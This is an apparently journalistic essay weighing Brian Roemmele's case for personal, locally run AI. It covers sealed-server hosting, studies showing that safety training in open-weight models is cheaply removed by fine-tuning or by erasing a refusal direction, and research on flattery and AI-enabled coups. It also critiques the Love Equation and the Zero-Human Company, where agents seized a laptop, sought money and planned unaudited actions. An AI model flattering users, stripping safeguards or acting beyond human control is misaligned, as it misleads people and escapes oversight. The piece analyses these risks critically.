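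Training a leading model is expensive, so the best open-weight models come from rich companies, many of them Chinese. Raffel fears that these companies will become less willing to release their models as costs rise. If that happened, an owner could keep using an old model for years, but it would fall steadily further behind hosted models and whatever attackers were using.

People who run their own AI also depend on the hardware market. Feng expects running one's own AI to become practical in 2027, but lists rising prices for graphics cards and memory among the pressures on users. Data centres are a large part of the reason. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). People who want to run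 their own AI are therefore competing for chips with the companies Roemmele wants them to escape.

This matters most to owners who want to run models too large for a gaming card. The newsletter *Owning your stack* estimates that a fully local setup costs $250,000, or about $50,000 a year over five years, roughly 20 times as much as current subscriptions. At that price, nearly everyone who wants the largest models will have to use someone else's computers.

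### Renting a computer that its operator can't read

A newer kind of hosting is meant to give those users most of the privacy of a local model. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts everything in it with keys that never leave the chip. Before sending a question, the user's device has the chip send a signed fingerprint of the software running in that area, a step known as attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that outside experts have inspected, the device encrypts the question so that it can be decrypted only inside the sealed area. The model reads the question and answers it there, and the company that runs the server sees only encrypted data. Apple has used a similar design for its Private Cloud Compute service since 2024.

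The user still has to trust several parties. The chip's maker must have designed it well and kept its signing keys safe. Someone competent must have checked the software. The app on the user's own device, which usually comes from the same company as the service, must compare the fingerprints. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to break the protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. The data centre's operators are best placed to do this.

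A personal AI that runs on its owner's hardware is easy to confuse with weaker services, such as the private aggregators described in *Owning your stack*. These aggregators pool many users' prompts, encrypt them in transit and in storage, and run open-weight models where they can. If a user insists on a leading closed model, the prompt still has to reach whoever hosts it.

Branwen prefers sealed servers to home computers, and calls local models a dangerous temptation. Relatives and thieves can get at a machine in a house, home internet connections fail, and most people don't want to maintain a server. Hobbyists can't pay for a full-time security team, so Branwen wants a start-up to do the work, beginning with customers who can afford more than $1,000 a month. That is over a hundred times the subscription that made Roemmele swear, and Branwen has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But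 the security argument is strong for anybody who would not keep a home server patched. The argument is weaker on independence, because a sealed server can stop its operator from reading the data, but the operator can still raise the price or switch the server off.

Raffel is closer to Roemmele. He wants people to run open-weight models on their own machines and tune them until each person has a model that writes and judges as they do. His reason is mainly economic. If working with someone is the only way to use their model, the model makes that person more valuable. Theft is therefore a bigger problem for Raffel than for Roemmele, because a thief would get the owner's skills as well as their secrets. So would an employer who insisted on keeping a copy. Raffel says responsible use would require some way to prevent this, and doesn't claim to have one.

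Roemmele relies on a grassroots movement and Branwen on a company, while Raffel wants governments to pay for the underlying models. Switzerland made a start in September 2025, when its public universities released Apertus, a model with open weights, training data and code. One version is small enough for a laptop. Apertus was well behind the best Chinese open-weight models of the time.

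## Would a personal AI for everyone make AI safer?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories feared that companies were racing to build systems they could not control. Roemmele was more worried about who would control such systems. He told people to "choose a side" and warned that this might be their last chance to own an AI.

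Roemmele argues, roughly, that powerful AI is coming no matter what anyone signs, and that whoever runs it will be able to watch and influence everyone else. In his view, a pause, or the licensing rules that might follow one, would leave that power with the few companies and governments that already have it. He concludes that people should get their own AI while they can, because the more people have one, the harder it is for anyone to dominate the rest.

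The pause itself would not have applied to personal AI, because GPT4All, the chatbot Roemmele recommended that spring, was far weaker than GPT-4. His prediction about what would come next has so far been wrong. The laboratories did not pause, and the models people can download in 2026 are much better than any they could have saved in 2023.

The rules of 2026 also place few restrictions on home users. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that release general-purpose models, but exempts open-source developers from some of these duties unless their model is among the most capable. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order on testing top models disclaims any licensing requirement. The models the government forced off the market that month were hosted.

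The most likely threat to the supply of open-weight models is in China, where many of the best ones come from. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Roemmele could still be right about future models, but he is very unlikely to be right about existing ones, because a government would have to find and delete every copy.

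### Models that nobody can recall

The same fact is the main safety objection to giving everyone a local model. If a company finds that criminals are using its hosted model, it can ban them, fix the model or switch it off. It can't do any of this when the model is a file on someone else's computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, makes this point about open-weight models in general. It adds that their safeguards are easier to remove and their misuse is harder to trace.

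Removing the safeguards takes little money or skill. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo that. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), using LoRA, the cheap training method that Nomic used for GPT4All. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the model's refusals on two sets of harmful requests to about 1 percent and left it about as capable as before. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues then found a method that needs no training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing in each of 13 open-weight chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing when they erased it.

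Attackers are already using such models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

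Some people conclude that the most capable models should stay on companies' servers. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher Davidad argues that the United States and China could still agree to restrict misuse. They would keep top capabilities behind classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies, instead of releasing them as open weights. Davidad was discussing the most advanced models, not Roemmele's proposal. But laptop models later gain similar capabilities, so a restriction on today's best models would eventually limit what people could run at home.

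There are good replies to the objection. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Some of the attackers used resold access, so they would have had AI even if nobody had published any weights. Defenders gain from open models too. A clinic that can't send its records or software to an outside company can use a local model to look for weaknesses, and researchers need the weights for experiments like the two above.

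These replies are fairly convincing for cyberattacks. They are weaker for households, because people who run an AI on an old computer at home are among the least likely to follow good security practice.

These arguments are much less convincing for biological weapons, because people can't patch the human body as they can software. According to the safety report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Open-weight models soon catch up, and users can remove the safeguards from those.

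A more promising answer is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, with no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering isn't a complete defense. But it suits personal AI unusually well, because an owner who wants help with letters, memories and household accounts loses nothing if the model knows little about pathogens.

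### Does spreading AI spread power?

Roemmele's fear of concentrated control deserves to be taken seriously, and people who work on AI safety share it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. One risk factor it identifies is close to Roemmele's worry: a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Another is that leaders might have AI systems loyal to them alone. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI workers that serve only their owner would remove that check.

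Roemmele wants everyone to have an AI with this kind of loyalty. That loyalty is fairly harmless in an AI that manages a pensioner's diary, but it can't be a general rule for AI because it is very dangerous in one that manages an army.

A small model for each person also does little to balance the power of a large company, which can use its data centre to run a stronger model and millions of copies of it. A local model lets people avoid depending on the company, which matters but is not the same as being able to resist it. Dash (2026) makes this more modest case in *indie AI takeover*. He argues that creators working in their own communities can now build AI tools for their specific needs, so people who want the benefits of AI no longer have to rely on a few billionaires. His case is about communities rather than individuals, which has an advantage for safety because other members may notice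 when a tool starts doing harm.

### Whom should a loyal AI serve?

People often call an AI "aligned" if it does what its makers or users want. For a personal AI, "aligned" could mean obeying the owner, looking after the owner's long-term good, or also respecting other people's interests. Suppose a woman is selling a house with a leaking roof. She is tired of viewings and tells her AI to accept the first offer and say nothing about the leak.

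An obedient AI would accept the offer and keep quiet about the leak. An AI that cares about her long-term good might urge her to hold out for a better price, but it would still hide the leak if it thought she would get away with it. An AI that also cares about the buyer would refuse to deceive them. Roemmele's requirement that the AI serve only its owner rules out that refusal, unless honesty also benefits her.

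Roemmele knows that obedience can go wrong. In 2026, on the *ReadMultiplex.com Podcast*, he discussed "With Folded Hands", a Jack Williamson story about androids whose only directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over all work, then ban sport and driving, drug people who are unhappy and operate on the brains of those who resist. He takes the story as a warning against surrendering our agency to benevolent machines. It is also a warning about the second kind of loyalty, because an AI that acts on its own idea of the owner's good may stop listening to the owner.

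Flattery is a more immediate problem. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

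Personal information seems to make excessive agreement worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without two weeks of conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a rise of 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Roemmele wants his AI to hold far more personal information than such a profile contains.

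The evidence on dependence is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the link doesn't prove that chatbots caused the harm. Roemmele has raised the same worry about companion robots that remember every detail of a person's life and never tire.

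All three studies used ordinary chatbots. A local AI has one clear advantage over those, because no company profits when its owner spends longer talking to it. But its flattery may be harder to catch, because the owner may be the only person who sees its replies and is the person least likely to notice that they are too kind. By contrast, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, many users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Owners who fine-tune a model on the replies they like best would be training it to flatter them. A local AI would be safer if it argued against its owner's important decisions by default and if the owner showed some of its advice to a friend.

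### When everyone has one

The buyer of the leaking house could have a personal AI too, and it would probably urge them to get a survey. The best argument for spreading AI widely is that each person's AI protects them from everyone else's. This protection works when the two sides are evenly matched and one can check what the other says.

Personal AIs that serve their owners faithfully don't always make them safer. The computer scientist Conitzer gives the example of two self-driving cars. One threatens to tailgate the other until the other's passenger gets scared, takes the wheel and pulls over. The second car calls this a bluff, and the first asks whether it wants to take the chance. Both cars may be serving their passengers faithfully, but both passengers are in more danger as a result. Conitzer, who is not responding to Roemmele, concludes that such tragedies can still happen when intelligent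 systems have the right values.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two AIs earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns an AI more whatever the other does, so two AIs that each serve only their owner will both defect and earn 1 point each instead of 3.

### The Love Equation

Roemmele believes he has solved this problem, and the rest of AI alignment with it. He dates the idea to a starry night in 1978, when he was thinking about alien intelligence. The summary of his December 2025 article by Roemmele starts from what he calls the First Principle, that every deliberate act by anything capable of choice comes down to giving love or receiving it. He expresses the dynamics as the Love Equation:

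dE/dt = β(C − D)E

LEQ Dynamics, which sells AI agents based on the equation, defines the terms on its page *Our Principles*. E is the amount of empathy and love in a system, and dE/dt is how fast that amount is changing. C is the average reward from cooperating, D is the average reward from defecting, and β (which the company writes as B) is how strongly the system responds to the difference between C and D.

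If C and D are constant, the equation is easy to solve. Dividing both sides by E and integrating over time gives

E(t) = E(0) × e^(β(C − D)t)

where E(0) is the empathy at the start. With β = 0.1, C = 3 and D = 1, empathy grows by a factor of e^0.2 per unit of time and doubles about every 3.5 units. If C and D swap places, it halves just as fast.

This is the formula for compound interest, which creates two problems. A system that starts with no empathy never gains any, because zero times anything is zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect empathy from a machine unless someone can show that it already has some. Empathy also grows without limit when C stays above D.

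Most importantly, empathy in the equation shrinks whenever cheating brings more benefit than cooperating, which is when people most need an AI to be good. A purely selfish AI would also cooperate when it benefits from doing so, so the equation gives no reason to trust a loving AI over a calculating one.

A similar formula in evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, describes how the share x of cooperators in a population changes: dx/dt = x(1 − x)(C − D). The extra factor, 1 − x, stops the share from rising above 100 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if AIs meet at random, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 4x + 1. C − D is then −(x + 1), which is negative for any share, so cooperation dies out.

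LEQ Dynamics would reply that society must change the rewards until C is greater than D. That is sensible advice, and contracts, courts and reputations do change rewards this way. But then those institutions are what make C greater than D, and the equation only restates the goal.

To use the equation in a real model, someone would have to measure C, D and E. Developers already give models numerical rewards during training, so they could set C above D by rewarding whatever they label cooperative. Others who have tried to apply the equation use C and D for how often agents cooperate and exploit, which is a different quantity. Either way, a person has to decide what counts as cooperation. An AI that hides the leaking roof cooperates with the seller and exploits the buyer. A commenter on *alignment via rational selfish cooperation*, writing about a different proposal, observes that cooperation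 is simple in the prisoner's dilemma but comes close to restating the alignment problem in the real world.

E is harder still, since nobody knows how to measure love in a language model. A fair test would measure behaviour instead. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one with a reward based on the equation and the other with an ordinary reward, and put both in situations where cheating would help them and nobody seems to be watching. Until a test like this shows that the first copy cheats less, the Love Equation is only a hope written in mathematical notation.

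### The company with no employees

In January 2026 Roemmele used the equation in an experiment he calls the Zero-Human Company, which he set up on a 12-year-old MacBook running Linux. He connected it to more than six terabytes of scanned technical papers that a bankrupt company had thrown away. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, acted as chief executive and held staff meetings every 15 minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did the work. Three local models Roemmele had built gave Claude guidance and, he says, regulated the others using the Love Equation.

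Roemmele says Claude controlled the whole laptop, downloaded hundreds of applications and asked for a debit card with $150 on it. Claude needed permission to use paid services, and Grok favored tight limits on Claude. The AIs were planning to restart the defunct company, perhaps without any human control.

The experiment does little to support the case for personal AI. Its chief executive and main worker were both hosted models, so it lacked the independence and privacy that Roemmele promises owners. A later project, Zero-Human Company @ Home, moves further from the original idea, because volunteers lend their old laptops to somebody else's company. The laptops receive small jobs over an encrypted connection and return the results. Roemmele calls this "air-gapped", a term that normally means a computer with no network connection.

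It is an even weaker argument for safety. Roemmele wrote, "I have yet to fully audit what these AI have schemed up", and added that he thought no harm had come to people or animals. He also said he would trust his life to the Love Equation. When an agent has full control of a computer, an internet connection and a request for money, somebody should read its plans before it acts on them. As far as his description shows, the laptop was at least separate from his other machines, and $150 is a small sum to risk.

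The company soon began paying its agents in a unit called JouleWork, which Roemmele defines as energy used, times a constant, times work done. He means this to reward efficiency, but under his formula an agent that uses twice the energy for the same work earns twice as much, unless the constant corrects for it. This is a small example of a common alignment failure, in which a designer rewards something other than what they want.

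He also proposes linking the wages to $ZHC, a crypto token on the Solana network. The company would buy and destroy tokens, making the rest scarcer and, he hopes, more valuable. Anyone who holds the token therefore has a reason to exaggerate the experiment's success. This doesn't show that Roemmele issued the token or profits from it, because a project's fans can create a token for it. Semafor's *claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* describes a man in Idaho who has Claude look after a tomato plant, and fans created the coin that helps pay for it.

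Priviso Live, a South African podcast about information security, is one of the few critics to discuss Roemmele by name. It contrasts his claims with studies in which leading AI agents succeeded at 2.5 percent of real professional tasks. Roemmele disputes that figure, which matches the best score in the first results of the *Remote Labor Index*, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025. They gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and assessed whether a client would have accepted the work.

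Roemmele expected the 2.5 percent figure to become outdated quickly, and it has, at least in software, where agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved a project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

But Sumner was supervising, and a company with no humans has to run without human supervision. *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul, 2026), a March survey that doesn't name Roemmele, explains why this is hard. If an agent gets 5 percent of its steps wrong, it has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 10 steps. Over 100 steps, a mistake is nearly certain. Agents can catch some of their own errors, so the actual risk is lower, but DeVaul found that the businesses doing well mostly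 had one person directing many agents. The Zero-Human Company also has a human chairman, Roemmele.
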